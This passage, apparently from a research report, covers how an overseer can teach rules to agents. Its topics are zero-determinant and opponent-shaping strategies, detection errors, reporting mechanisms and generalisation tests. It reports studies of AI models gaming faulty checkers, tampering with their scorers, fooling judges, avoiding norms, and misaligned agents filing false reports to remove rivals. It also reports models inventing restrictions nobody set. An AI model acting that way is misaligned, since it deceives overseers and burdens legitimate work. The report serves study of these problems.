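Extortion can also work better when the extortioner has other powers. In one treatment of *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, partners could be replaced, and the 13 players who extorted earned 27.1 cents on average, compared with 22.1 cents for those who did not. Without such an advantage, extortion often fails. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* that people tried to extort one another, but cooperation broke down unless extortion was part of an equilibrium of the game.

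### The case for generosity

An overseer that wants the carrier off the strip has no need to earn more than the carrier does. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, define generous strategies as those with which both players get the payoff for mutual cooperation or the generous player gets less than the other. The strongly generous program in the experiment by Hilbe and colleagues played 1, 2/11, 1, 4/11, which enforces

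3 − s_O = 3(3 − s_C).

If the carrier averages less than 3, the overseer's average falls below 3 by three times as much. The table compares this strategy with the others and lists the overseer's average first.

| Overseer's strategy | Carrier always crosses | Carrier always goes round | Carrier's gain from going round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing the carrier's payoff at 2 | 0.75, 2 | 3.67, 2 | 0 |
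| Extortion with a ratio of 3 | 1, 1 | 3.73, 1.91 | 0.91 |
| Strong generosity | 0.69, 2.23 | 3, 3 | 0.77 |
| Mild generosity | 0.86, 1.57 | 3, 3 | 1.43 |

Another of the experiment's programs used mild generosity, which plays 1, 1/13, 1, 2/13. This strategy gives the carrier the largest incentive of the four and still splits the benefits of cooperation equally. The risk is that the carrier never adapts, in which case the overseer would do slightly better by always going first.

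Stewart and Plotkin also give an evolutionary argument for generosity. In their simulations, individuals tend to copy strategies that earn more. Extortioners do badly in all but very small populations, because two extortioners who meet both get the payoff for mutual defection. When any strategy that remembers one round could arise, larger populations spent over 100 times longer near the most durable generous strategies than expected by chance. These strategies cannot be too forgiving. In a population of 100, the opponent's shortfall must be at least about 51 per cent of the generous player's, or another strategy can spread.

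That argument matters less when a single overseer faces a single carrier, because nobody is copying anyone. In the Edge discussion, the mathematicians Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak make a related point about the word "evolutionary" in Press and Dyson's title. They write that the opponents in that paper adapt, but that evolution requires a population. The experiments with people are therefore better evidence for choosing generosity on the site, at least as a starting point.

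### Choosing moves for their effect on learning

Zero-determinant strategies are fixed in advance. In opponent shaping, the overseer is itself a learner and chooses its moves partly for how they will change what the other learns. The method that introduced the idea, known as LOLA, comes from *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017). Let V₁ and V₂ be the expected payoffs of the overseer and the carrier, and let θ₁ and θ₂ be numbers that describe their strategies. An ordinary learner changes θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂), as if the other's strategy would stay the same. A LOLA learner instead tries to increase

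V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η × ∂V₂/∂θ₂.

Here Δθ₂ is the step that the carrier is about to take to improve its own payoff, and η is how fast it learns. With one number for each player and a learning rate δ for the overseer, the update is approximately

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ [∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η × (∂V₁/∂θ₂) × (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)].

Suppose the overseer never gives way after a crossing, and gives way with probability w after a trip round the strip. The carrier goes round with probability y, and both probabilities are now 0.5. If the carrier's behaviour stayed the same, raising w would reduce the overseer's payoff by 0.75 points per unit, so an ordinary learner would lower w. But a higher w also makes going round more rewarding for the carrier. With the payoffs above, both factors in the shaping term equal 3, so the term is 9η. A LOLA learner therefore raises w if η is more than 1/12.

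In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two LOLA learners learned a strategy close to tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that this surprised the researchers, because conventionally trained agents kept defecting.

LOLA requires a lot of knowledge about the opponent. According to *COLA* (2022), it uses the opponent's parameters and assumes that the opponent takes simple steps to improve its own payoff, at a rate the user has to guess. The learner can estimate the parameters from the opponent's behaviour, as *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) notes, but it still has to assume how the opponent learns. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) attributes LOLA's failures to learners that act on the assumption that the opponent will respond. If the carrier in the example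 does not learn at all, an overseer that assumes η = 0.2 will keep raising w and lose points with every increase.

Later methods assume less. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) uses one called Advantage Alignment, which also works with more than two agents. It favours actions that benefit the other agents when recent events have gone well for the learner, and actions that harm them when events have gone badly. This resembles reciprocity, but the learner has to estimate how good each action is for everyone else. Model-free shaping avoids this estimate by treating a long stretch of the opponent's learning as a single game and adjusting the shaper's strategy according to the total result.

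### Shaping language models

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) applied model-free shaping to two copies of Gemma 2, a language model with 2 billion parameters, with one copy as the shaper and the other as its opponent. The opponent updated its weights after every 20-round episode to improve its own score. The shaper updated only after every five episodes, so that it could learn how its moves affected the opponent's updates. Each model chose its move by producing a single symbol, and the two could not exchange messages, but both received a description of the game and its payoffs in words. The experiment therefore mainly tested the difference in goals, rather than the lack of a shared language or world model.

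Two ordinary learners ended up defecting against each other, earning 1 point each per round. With a shaper, the shaper averaged 3.96 and its opponent 0.10. The opponent could have guaranteed itself at least 1 by always defecting, so the shaper had misled the opponent's learning rather than offered it a good bargain. Zero-determinant extortion cannot do this, because it makes cooperating in the opponent's interest.

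One variant is more useful for enforcement. Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the shaper's payoffs so that it gained most from mutual cooperation, and left the opponent's unchanged. All runs then settled on mutual cooperation, and the opponent averaged 2.86 instead of 1. An overseer with the right aim could therefore get an agent to comply without changing its goals or making it worse off. But the experiments used one small model and games with two moves each. Each trial had 500 rounds, and training took 200 to 300 epochs, so an overseer could not practise like this on a strip with a live cable.

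An agent can be open to shaping even when its weights are fixed. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained small sequence models to play 100-round games against many different opponents. The models learned to work out an opponent's strategy during a game and adapt to it. When the researchers froze one of these models and trained a new agent against it, the new agent learned to extort it. When two such extortioners trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. A capable agent may therefore shape an overseer that is trying to shape it.

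Larger language models do not always adapt well to a fixed strategy. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) had five open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters play 30-round games against the four programs from the experiment by Hilbe and colleagues. The three models trained to reason before answering cooperated 29 percentage points more often with the generous programs than with the extortionate ones. The two trained mainly to follow instructions cooperated 3 points less often with the generous programs. One of these two, Llama, cooperated more often after the program had exploited it than after mutual cooperation.

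Full cooperation is the most profitable reply to all four programs, so an agent that cared only about its total would show no difference, although Jung and colleagues treat a large difference as a sign of skill. The reasoning models behaved more like the people in the original experiment, and their games against extortion often ended near mutual defection. In its written reasoning, one model assumed that the program would cooperate with some fixed probability p and compared 4p + 1 points for defecting with 3p for cooperating. Defecting always scores higher in that comparison, which ignores how a move affects the program's later cooperation. A reminder that the best move in one round might not give the best total raised one model's difference from 53 to 80 points, mostly by keeping cooperation high under generosity, while cooperation under extortion still collapsed.

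### What each method has to know

These methods require the overseer to know the agent's payoffs, how it learns, or both. The overseer does not have to announce a rule, and the agent does not need a concept of the strip.

| Method | The agent's payoffs | How the agent learns |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing its payoff | Their relative sizes | Nothing |
| Extortion or generosity | Their relative sizes | That it adapts to improve its payoff |
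| LOLA | How they depend on both strategies | Its learning rule, its speed and its current strategy |
| Advantage Alignment | An estimate of how good each action is for it | That it learns from the value of its actions |
| Model-free shaping | Nothing in principle | Nothing in advance, but many rounds of watching it learn |

A zero-determinant strategy requires only the relative sizes of the carrier's payoffs, because it enforces a linear relation between the players' average payoffs. If the carrier values everything twice as much as the overseer supposes, fixing its payoff at 2 actually fixes it at 4, but its incentives stay in the same proportion. The overseer still needs to know the relative spacing of the four payoffs. It cannot learn this by watching the carrier's ordinary behaviour, nor can it measure the spacing by varying payments, because it has nothing to pay with.

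### When the agent is playing a different game

The calculations above assume that the overseer has specified the game correctly. Suppose it plays the strongly generous strategy, but crossing while the truck gives way is worth 8 to the carrier instead of 5. A carrier that always crosses then averages 3.15, more than the 3 it gets by always going round, so the strategy encourages the crossings it was meant to prevent. This happens whenever such a crossing is worth more than 7.5 to the carrier. The overseer would see only that the carrier kept crossing, and might conclude that the carrier was slow to learn.

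The payoffs may also depend on something the overseer can't observe. Liu, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Positive and Negative Determinant Strategies in Repeated Games with Behavior-Value Inconsistency*, give each player a hidden inclination to cooperate or defect and a lower payoff for acting against it. They prove that exact control is then impossible. Under some conditions, a player can still keep the opponent's average payoff below a ceiling. This limits what the agent can gain by breaking the rule, but doesn't by itself make following the rule more attractive.

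If the carrier does not mind waiting at the junction, the overseer cannot influence it. The carrier's payoff from each route does not depend on whether the truck gives way, so no pattern of giving way can change its average payoff. The same difficulty arises in choosing a penalty for an agent with unknown goals, except that here the overseer can choose only its own conduct.

A different world model can also change the list of moves. The overseer assumes the carrier either crosses or goes round, but the carrier may discover it can use another junction or wait until the truck has gone. The table has no payoffs for those trips, so the relation between the averages no longer holds. The carrier might also notice that the truck sometimes gives way but attribute this to traffic. It can still adapt without knowing the real reason, as long as its learning picks up the connection between its last route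 and the truck's next move.

The overseer can test on the trial strip whether the carrier responds to that connection. It plays the mildly generous strategy for several hundred trips, and for several hundred more it gives way equally often but at random. If the carrier goes round more often when the truck's behaviour depends on the carrier's, it is responding. If there is no difference, the carrier may not care about the junction, may not have detected the pattern or may not learn from it. The overseer can try making its response more obvious, for example by always giving way after a trip round the strip and never after a crossing. If that fails too, the overseer needs another behaviour of its own that matters to the carrier, or the power to block the carrier.

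## Detecting violations and keeping enforcement from being gamed

A penalty can teach the carrier about the strip only if the overseer knows when the carrier has crossed it. Police can question a suspect and usually recognise the act they are investigating, but an overseer without a shared language cannot ask the carrier why it stopped at the edge of the strip. The carrier may have obeyed the warning, broken down or found the spot where the sensor fails.

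The overseer may also misread what it sees. A carrier that nudges a pallet onto the strip could be storing it, clearing its own path or sending the load across without following it. Since the overseer does not know which actions the agent treats as distinct options, it needs a definition of a violation that does not depend on the agent's intent.

### Defining a violation by its effects

Polinsky and Shavell's *Law, Public Enforcement of* (2008) compares strict liability, under which people pay whenever they cause harm, with fault-based liability, under which they pay only if they behaved badly. To apply a fault standard, an authority has to know what proper behaviour would have been and whether the person met it. Under strict liability, it only has to measure the harm, so strict liability suits an overseer that cannot interpret the agent's conduct.

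Harm may be too rare to teach the agent anything, though. Polinsky and Shavell distinguish penalties for a dangerous act, such as storing chemicals in a substandard tank, from penalties for the resulting spill. Suppose one crossing in 50 damages the cable, each crossing gains the carrier 4 units of charge, and the overseer detects everything. To deter crossing, a penalty for each crossing has to exceed 4 units, but a penalty for damage alone has to exceed 200, which is impossible if the battery holds 100. If only damage were penalized, the carrier would also cross about 50 times for each penalty it received.

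On the other hand, a penalty for harm covers methods the overseer never thought of, such as pushing loads across. The overseer can get some of both advantages by penalising an effect that comes before the harm. A pressure plate on the ground above the cable would respond to every crossing, whether by wheels or pallets.

### What detection errors cost

Polinsky and Shavell give a version of the earlier condition for a faulty sensor that separates the two kinds of error. Let p be the chance that the overseer examines a trip, ε₁ the chance that it then misses a crossing, and ε₂ the chance that it penalises a carrier that went round. Crossing stops paying when

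p × (1 − ε₁ − ε₂) × s > g.

If the overseer examines half of all trips and makes no errors, a penalty of just over 8 units outweighs a gain of 4. If, among the trips it examines, it misses 20 per cent of crossings and wrongly penalises 10 per cent of trips that go round, the penalty has to exceed 11.4 units. Swapping the two error rates leaves this threshold unchanged.

In *Judicial Error and Cooperation*, Markussen, Putterman and Tyran (2014) tested how errors in punishment affect contributions when people can keep their money or put it into a common fund. A fine took 60 or 80 per cent of whatever they kept. In some conditions there was a 25 or 50 per cent chance that people would be fined however much they had contributed, and in others the same chance that nobody would be fined. Both kinds of error reduced contributions by the same amount. Participants would pay more to prevent false penalties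 than to prevent missed violations, but their own expected losses explained the difference.

Rizzolli and Stanca (2009), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, argue that false penalties can do more damage than missed violations if people are averse to risk or loss, or care about fair procedure. Markussen and colleagues report that false penalties had a slightly stronger effect in their experiment, where one player could take another's money. These players already knew what the fines were for. Errors cause more trouble for an agent that has to work this out, because they also hide the pattern it has to learn.

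Let a be the share of crossings that bring a penalty and b the share of trips round that bring one. For the difference to stand out from chance by two standard errors, the agent needs roughly

n = 4 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)²

trips by each route. With a at 0.5 and b at 0.1, that is about 9 trips. If false penalties raise b to 0.3, it is 46, and if they raise b to 0.4, it is 196. Missed crossings have a similar effect. With b still at 0.1, a fall in a from 0.5 to 0.2 raises the number from 9 to 100.

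Researchers who train language models have studied the same gap between the two rates. In their work a program checks each answer and rewards the ones it accepts. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse a common training method that compares several answers to one question and reinforces those that score better than the rest. They define

J = (share of good answers accepted) − (share of bad answers accepted).

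In the model, the learner improves when J is above zero, drifts when J is zero and learns the wrong behaviour when J is negative. With J at 0.5, training takes about twice as many steps as with a perfect checker but reaches the same result. In experiments with a small language model that wrote Python code, learning also switched from improving to getting worse as J fell below zero.

Learners can therefore tolerate a lot of random error. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), raising both error rates from 5 to 30 per cent lowered the best average score only from 0.892 to 0.869, although each figure comes from a single run. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies and found that random errors mostly slow learning, but also lower the final result when training time is limited. They also report that accepting bad answers does more harm than rejecting good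 ones when J is the same. For an overseer, missed violations would then be the worse error, the opposite of what Rizzolli and Stanca argue for people. Which error matters more probably depends on the learner, so an overseer of an unfamiliar agent has no reason to neglect either.

The models in these experiments could read their tasks, so they shared a language and most of a world model with the overseer. The results show how faulty feedback affects a learner that can already roughly identify the kind of act the feedback is about.

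### Errors that the agent can find

Errors the agent can trigger are more dangerous than random ones. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues, who trained a model on arithmetic with deliberately faulty checkers. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the share of correct answers ended at 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent under an accurate checker. When it accepted any answer beginning with "Certainly", the share levelled off at 64.3 per cent. The model did not exploit a fault that worked only half the time.

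A sensor that randomly misses one crossing in five weakens the penalty a little. A sensor with a blind spot covering 2 per cent of the strip's edge looks better in an inspection, but once the carrier finds the gap, every crossing may go through it. The carrier can exploit the gap without knowing that a sensor exists, by repeating crossings that went unpunished.

The overseer has to measure its error rates again as the agent learns. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that rejected 68 per cent of wrong answers from weaker models but only 17 per cent of those from stronger ones. The comparison involved different models rather than one model in training, so it is only indirect evidence that a checker gets worse as a particular agent improves.

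A second sensor can help. Suppose each of two sensors misses 20 per cent of crossings and gives a false alarm on 10 per cent of trips round, and their errors are independent. If either sensor can trigger the penalty, the overseer misses 4 per cent of crossings and wrongly penalises 19 per cent of trips round. If both must agree, it misses 36 per cent and wrongly penalises 1 per cent. The gap between the penalty rates for crossings and for trips round is 0.70 with one sensor, 0.77 when either of two can trigger the penalty, and 0.63 when both must agree.

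In practice, errors are rarely independent. Gupta and Joshi report that a panel of nine leading language models, used as judges, provided only about as much information as two independent votes. Two cameras of the same make may both fail in fog, so a camera and a pressure plate are a better pair.

### When agents report one another

An overseer that cannot watch everything might rely on other agents to report violations. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) tested this with language models in three simulated environments. In the first, marketing agents posted on social media and competed for votes from 64 simulated users. In the second, pairs of chatbots answered the same request and simulated users chose the better answer. In the third, agents fished from a shared lake they could exhaust. The norms came from real documents, such as Meta's advertising rules and the United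 Nations code for responsible fishing.

Half the agents in each simulation were misaligned. Ye and Steinhardt produced some of these by training a model on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations. They produced others with prompts, which ranged from telling an agent to win at all costs to explicitly telling it to use reports as a weapon. Any agent could report another, and a removed agent earned nothing for the rest of the 15 rounds.

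The prompts stated the norms in plain language that all the agents could understand. The misaligned agents differed from the overseer only in their goals. The study is therefore relevant to how an overseer should judge evidence of violations, but offers little insight into how to teach a rule to an agent that cannot be told the rule in words.

The agents trained on bad advice and insecure code broke the norms more often than the others. In the social media and chatbot environments, they also filed many more false reports, though nobody had trained or told them to. Some wrote in their reasoning that a report could eliminate a competitor. When every report led to immediate removal, these two environments lost well-behaved agents almost as fast as misaligned ones. A second model, GPT-OSS-120B, behaved similarly.

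In the fishing environment, the same kind of agent reported mostly real violations. A marketing agent gains when any competitor disappears, whereas a fishing agent gains most when overfishers are removed. This suggests that an overseer should, where it can, ensure that a reporter benefits only if the accused really broke the rule. However, the fishing agents' incentive did not protect the lake from agents prompted to win at all costs. They reported almost everyone, and most of the agents were gone within three rounds.

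Ye and Steinhardt counted a report as false if a language-model judge had found no violation by the accused agent. A more expensive judge agreed with the first on 81 to 89 per cent of agents and tended to find more violations. Some of the "false" reports may therefore have been true, but that would not easily explain why misaligned agents filed so many more of them.

### Five ways to judge a report

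Ye and Steinhardt compared five mechanisms:

- **Naive** removes every agent that anyone reports.
- **Checked** has a small language model examine the accused agent's recent actions, and removes the agent only if the model finds a clear violation.
- **Backfire** does the same, but removes the reporter if the model rejects the report.
- **RepVote** gives each agent a reputation based on its past reports. A report adds the reporter's reputation to a suspicion score for the accused, and the small model examines the case only when that score reaches a threshold.
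- **EscRepVote** works like RepVote, but gives each further false report by the same agent more weight than the last.

Let v be the number of an agent's reports that the small model has confirmed and f the number it has rejected. Reputation is

ρ = (2 + v) / (3 + v + φ),

where φ is the weight of the false reports. The 2 and the 3 come from a starting assumption equivalent to two valid reports and one false one, so a new agent has a reputation of 2/3. The threshold for an examination is also 2/3, which means that one report from a new agent is enough.

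The rules differ in how they calculate φ. Take an agent with two valid and two false reports. RepVote counts both kinds equally, so φ = 2 and the reputation is 4/7, or about 0.57. If each false report counts three times, φ = 6 and the reputation is 4/11, or about 0.36. EscRepVote counts the first false report three times and the second six times, so φ = 9 and the reputation is 4/14, or about 0.29. Under all three rules, this agent can no longer trigger an examination alone. Two reports from agents like it would trigger one under the first two rules, but EscRepVote would require three.

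Escalation matters most against an agent that mixes true reports with false ones to protect its reputation. Such an agent could make 100 false reports out of 300 under RepVote without falling below the threshold. That number drops to 42 if each false report counts three times, and to 9 under EscRepVote.

Ye and Steinhardt compared the mechanisms by the ratio of norm-breaking agents removed to innocent agents removed. Random removal would score 1. The table lists scores against agents trained on bad advice and insecure code, then results over all 12 combinations of environment and type of misaligned agent.

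| Mechanism | Social media | Chatbot | Fishing | Lowest score of 12 | First or second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 | 0 of 12 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 | 3 of 12 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 | 6 of 12 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 | 4 of 12 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 | 11 of 12 |

Backfire performed best in five combinations, all with agents whose prompts encouraged them to abuse reports. It soon removes agents that file many false reports. But it also removes agents for honest mistakes, and with trained agents in the chatbot environment it did worse than chance. EscRepVote never removes an agent for a false report. It also used less compute on examinations than Checked in 8 of the 12 combinations, because it ignored reports from agents with poor records.

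An overseer that does not know what kind of agents it faces should therefore prefer EscRepVote, but small differences between scores mean little. In the social media environment, the same version of EscRepVote scored 2.76 over the eight runs reported in the table and 3.40 in a separate test of four runs.

Escalation also has a drawback that may not show up in 15 rounds. An honest agent that is wrong in one report out of 20 has a reputation of about 0.68 after 100 reports, just above the threshold, but about 0.54 after 200. At this error rate, its reputation eventually falls towards zero. An overseer that expects to run the system for years could let old mistakes expire.

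The design also limits the results, because each agent was either good or bad, removal was the only penalty, and no agent tried to deceive the small model that examined the reports. The mechanisms also assume an honest judge, whereas the host in the CoordX experiments cheated.

Carriers could report without a language, for example by pressing a button when another carrier crosses. The overseer would have to check that carriers were not using the button to get rid of rivals. It could compare each report with its own sensor data and keep a record for each carrier, since the reputation formula needs only two counts.

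### Arranging for a rule not to apply

An agent can also game a rule without deceiving any sensor. Suppose the carrier may cross the strip when the path round it is blocked. If it drops a pallet on the path and then crosses, it has still followed the rule as written. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, calls this norm avoidance. One of the thesis's examples is a tram that may break the speed limit only when it is late. It waits at a stop to earn more by picking up extra passengers, and then speeds. Another, from work by Neufeld and colleagues, is a version of Pac-Man in which the player may eat ghosts only in self-defence when next to an orange one. Eating ghosts earns points, so the player has a reason to seek out orange ghosts.

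An agent that learns by trial and error can discover such a trick without understanding the rule. The carrier only has to find that crossings after a dropped pallet bring no penalty.

Alcaraz says that a norm is "defeated" when an exception suspends it. An agent that then acts against the norm is avoiding it unless it has one of two excuses:

- Something outside the agent's control defeated the norm, and the agent could not reach its goal in a way that complied with it.
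- The agent defeated the norm while pursuing a goal by permitted means, and had no permitted way of reaching that goal that would have left the norm in force.

The formal definition seems to require both excuses at once, which could hardly happen, but Alcaraz's worked examples accept either.

The definition depends on whether the agent is responsible for the exception. Let Q_D(s, a) be the agent's estimate of whether the norm will stay in force if it takes action a in situation s, where 0 means that it will and −1 that it will not. The agent is responsible if some other action x was available for which

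Q_D(s, x) > Q_D(s, a).

If the carrier could have driven on with the pallet, it is responsible for dropping it, because driving on has a value of 0 and dropping the pallet has a value of −1. The carrier is not responsible if a landslide has already blocked the path, because every action then has a value of −1.

Alcaraz proposes three remedies, each of which ranks the agent's aims in strict order. An agent using the simplest, Lex, first minimises violations, then avoids acting against norms that it has itself defeated, and only then maximises its reward. A Lex-C agent also tries to reach its goals, and to choose the most compliant way of doing so, before it maximises reward. Lex-O also excuses an agent that defeated a norm while pursuing another legitimate goal. For example, a tram that waits at a crowded stop to serve more people may end up late without having planned to speed.

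In six small test cases, an agent that only maximised reward behaved correctly in one. Lex succeeded in four, Lex-C in five and Lex-O in all six. The cases were simple and involved no chance, and Alcaraz decided what counted as correct. The agents needed no language, because at every step they received a signal indicating whether they had complied with or defeated a norm. But the designer had chosen their goals and divided their world into states, so the cases did not test enforcement on agents that share no goals or world model with the overseer.

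An overseer cannot build these priorities into an unfamiliar agent, but it can apply the test of responsibility from outside. If a camera shows the carrier dropping the pallet, the overseer can penalise the crossing as usual. Better still, it can base exceptions on facts that the carrier cannot influence, or require the carrier to wait until a person has cleared the path. Waiting removes the benefit of blocking the path deliberately, but it also delays a carrier that did not cause the blockage.

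Alcaraz leaves open what to do about agents that cooperate, such as one carrier that blocks the path so that another can cross. A test of each carrier's responsibility would clear the one that crossed. The overseer could instead compare how often the path is blocked when carriers are working nearby and when they are not.

### Signs of gaming

The clearest sign of gaming is a measured score that keeps improving while an independent check stalls or gets worse. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a model's most common answer to each question was treated as correct when assigning rewards. Within about 260 training steps, the accuracy of those rewards fell from about 80 to 48 per cent, while the rewards kept rising.

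On the site, trip times could serve as a check. Suppose going round takes 10 minutes and crossing takes 6. If the sensor records no crossings but the average trip takes 7 minutes, the carrier either is crossing on about three trips in four or has found a shorter way round.

A gap between two measures does not prove gaming, since a faulty measure can be too generous from the start. Gupta and Joshi cite a set of programming tests that passed too much wrong code, which inflated a model's training score by about 8 points. The model's results on other tests did not suffer, and the share of wrong code that passed did not grow over 800 steps. The overseer should be more concerned if the gap widens as the agent gains experience.

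Behaviour may also become oddly uniform. After training against a judge that over-rewarded certain opening phrases, 94 per cent of one model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". A carrier that starts approaching the strip at one point, or only in fog, may have found a weakness in the sensor. The overseer can test this by moving the sensor and changing nothing else. If the number of recorded crossings then jumps, the carrier had probably learned where the sensor failed. If a path is blocked more often once blocking it becomes profitable, that suggests norm avoidance.

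An agent that fails to cheat at first may still succeed later. When models could tamper with the program that scored them, some tried and failed, went back to honest work, and later succeeded, most readily when honest work brought little reward.

Adding accurate checks to faulty ones helps, but the accurate checks may have to be frequent. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, using a fully reliable checker at every tenth training step turned the milder failures into delays. Preventing a complete collapse took a reliable check at every second step, and even then the model kept producing the phrase that fooled the faulty checker.

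The overseer should also keep at least one check that never leads to a penalty, so that the agent cannot learn what passes it. This works only if the check differs enough from the one the agent trains against. Gupta and Joshi describe models that learned to satisfy one language-model judge and also fooled a second, stronger judge. Tyre marks in freshly raked sand would therefore be a better hidden check on the carrier than another camera.

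## Testing whether the agent has learned the rule or only the penalty

Sensors and hidden checks can show that the carrier stays off the strip, but not that it has learned the rule. The carrier may have memorised one route on which it never loses charge, or it may be following the other carriers. It may avoid a much larger area than the overseer marked. It may also stay off the strip because it has stopped moving and no longer makes deliveries. Ruling out each of these explanations takes a different change of conditions, so the overseer needs several tests.

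| Test | On the site | What a pass counts against |
|---|---|---|
| New situations | The carrier starts from other points, with other loads and destinations | A memorised route |
| A new place | The overseer marks a strip on different ground | A habit tied to one location |
| Irrelevant habits | The other carriers all take up a harmless habit, such as pausing at a gate | Copying |
| No penalties | Crossing the trial strip no longer costs charge | Obedience that lasts only as long as the penalties |
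| Work done | The overseer counts deliveries during all the other tests | Safety through inactivity |

As in the test for conformity, the carrier needs a reason to cross the strip, so the overseer should choose starting points and destinations whose shortest route crosses it. If a carrier that has not learned the rule would cross on nine trips in ten, it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of staying off the strip three times in a row. If it would cross on only half its trips, the overseer needs ten trips for the same confidence.

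The test without penalties should come last, because each unpunished crossing gives the agent evidence that the rule has lapsed. A carrier that starts crossing during this test may have understood the old rule perfectly. None of the studies below withdrew penalties from agents that had already learned a rule, so none of them ran this test.

### Fifty hidden rules in a café

*NormGym*, a benchmark from November 2026, combines most of the other tests. A newcomer joins a simulated community of six to ten agents in a café. It has two things to do, such as reach a seat and then leave, while a hidden rule applies to everyone. The researchers invented 50 arbitrary rules, so that a model could not know them from its training:

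- 12 limit where agents may go, for example by forbidding them to leave through the bottom door.
- 11 limit how or when they move, for example only on even-numbered turns.
- 16 set the shape of a queue, for example one that bends two steps to the left.
- 11 share out seats, doors and space, for example by sending agents in orange to the left door.

An agent can break any of these rules. When it does, it loses 20 points, as much as it earns for completing both parts of its task, and a red cross visible to everyone marks it for one step.

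The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the rule. At least one other agent ignores it, so there are violations to observe. The language models write their best guess at the rule as they go. The researchers then freeze the last guess and run three new episodes in the café, with new positions and goals, and three in another place, such as a bank or a library. In every episode, the shortest route breaks the rule. Joint success means completing the whole task without a violation.

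| Newcomer | Joint success, café | Joint success, new place | Task success, café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| Four smaller open models | 0–3.3% | 0–4.0% | 3.0–49.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
| Best human attempt at each rule | 88.0% | 88.0% | 100% |
| A planner that ignores the rule | 0% | 0% | 100% |

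When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the rule, about five in six of its failures in the café disappeared, so its main difficulty was finding the rule, not following it. The two strongest models lost only a few points in a new place, which suggests that most of what they had learned was not tied to the café. The one clear exception was rules about where agents may go, for which GPT-5.6 Sol's joint success fell from 69.4 per cent in the café to 44.4 per cent elsewhere.

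The human score of 88 per cent counts only the best attempt at each rule. Fifty people each attempted two of the 25 rules, so each rule had about four attempts. The score shows that people can solve these tasks, but an ordinary person might score much lower.

### What the models learned from

The stronger models' guesses improved quickly during the first 50 steps and then levelled off well short of the right answer, even though the models kept breaking the rules and losing points. Their guesses improved most after their own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all when other agents complied.

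In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents must not move within six cells of anyone from another group. Over the next 56 steps, it saw other agents make 173 such moves without a penalty, but it changed this belief only when it lost points itself. Human participants said they had relied mainly on watching others, or on both watching others and their own mistakes.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored all the guesses, including its own, so these findings depend on how well it judged them. Human raters agreed with 209 of 300 of its judgements and disagreed with 41, so the broad pattern is probably right, but small differences may not be.

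A new carrier that learns the way these do would gain little from watching experienced carriers go round. It would probably have to cross and lose charge itself, which is another reason to begin on the trial strip.

The models also inferred rules that did not exist. Claude Opus 5 often listed four or more rules at once. Of all the rules it listed, 43 per cent were not rules of the community, and another 29 per cent only repeated its instructions. When the true rule was a queue that bent to the left, it identified the queue but added a required exit route and several areas to keep out of. Joint success does not count such additions as errors if the agent still completes its task. On a real site they would slow the carrier, because it would go round ground that nobody had marked, and only the test on unmarked ground would reveal them.

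### When penalties teach an agent to wait

*NormGym* also tested learners that started with no language and no experience. For each rule, the researchers trained a new neural network by trial and error for a million steps in the café. They used two designs, a plain network and one with extra layers to detect spatial patterns, and trained each with and without penalties.

Without penalties, the plain network completed its task in all 150 café test episodes, 10 of them (6.7 per cent) without a violation. With penalties, its task success fell to 10.7 per cent, while the number of episodes it completed without a violation rose only to 12 (8.0 per cent). The spatial network's task success fell from 98.3 to 16.0 per cent, and the share of episodes it completed without a violation rose from 8.7 to 12.7 per cent.

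Both networks had learned to wait. They stood still on about 55 per cent of steps, and in about a fifth of episodes they never moved. The scoring partly explains this. Suppose the rule allows movement only on even-numbered turns. A learner that does not know this and makes 20 moves in a row breaks the rule ten times, losing 200 points and earning 20. If it waits through an entire 200-step training episode, it loses a tenth of a point per step, or only 20 points. Waiting is therefore the better choice until the learner has found the rule, but while it waits it gets no evidence about which moves the rule allows.

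The results for different kinds of rule fit this explanation. The plain network reached joint success in a third of the episodes with rules about places, which an agent can break only at particular cells. It never did with rules about timing or queues, which can make almost any step a violation.

However, the comparison does not isolate the penalty for breaking the rule. The researchers removed a 5-point collision penalty at the same time, so some of the waiting may have been a way to avoid other agents. They also trained each network only once per rule.

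Rewarding progress reduced the waiting but did not teach the rule. When the agent gained points for each step towards the goal and lost points for each step back, the plain network's task success rose from 10.7 to 39.0 per cent, but its joint success rose only from 8.0 to 8.7 per cent. The spatial network's task success rose from 16.0 to 54.7 per cent, while its joint success fell from 12.7 to 7.3 per cent.

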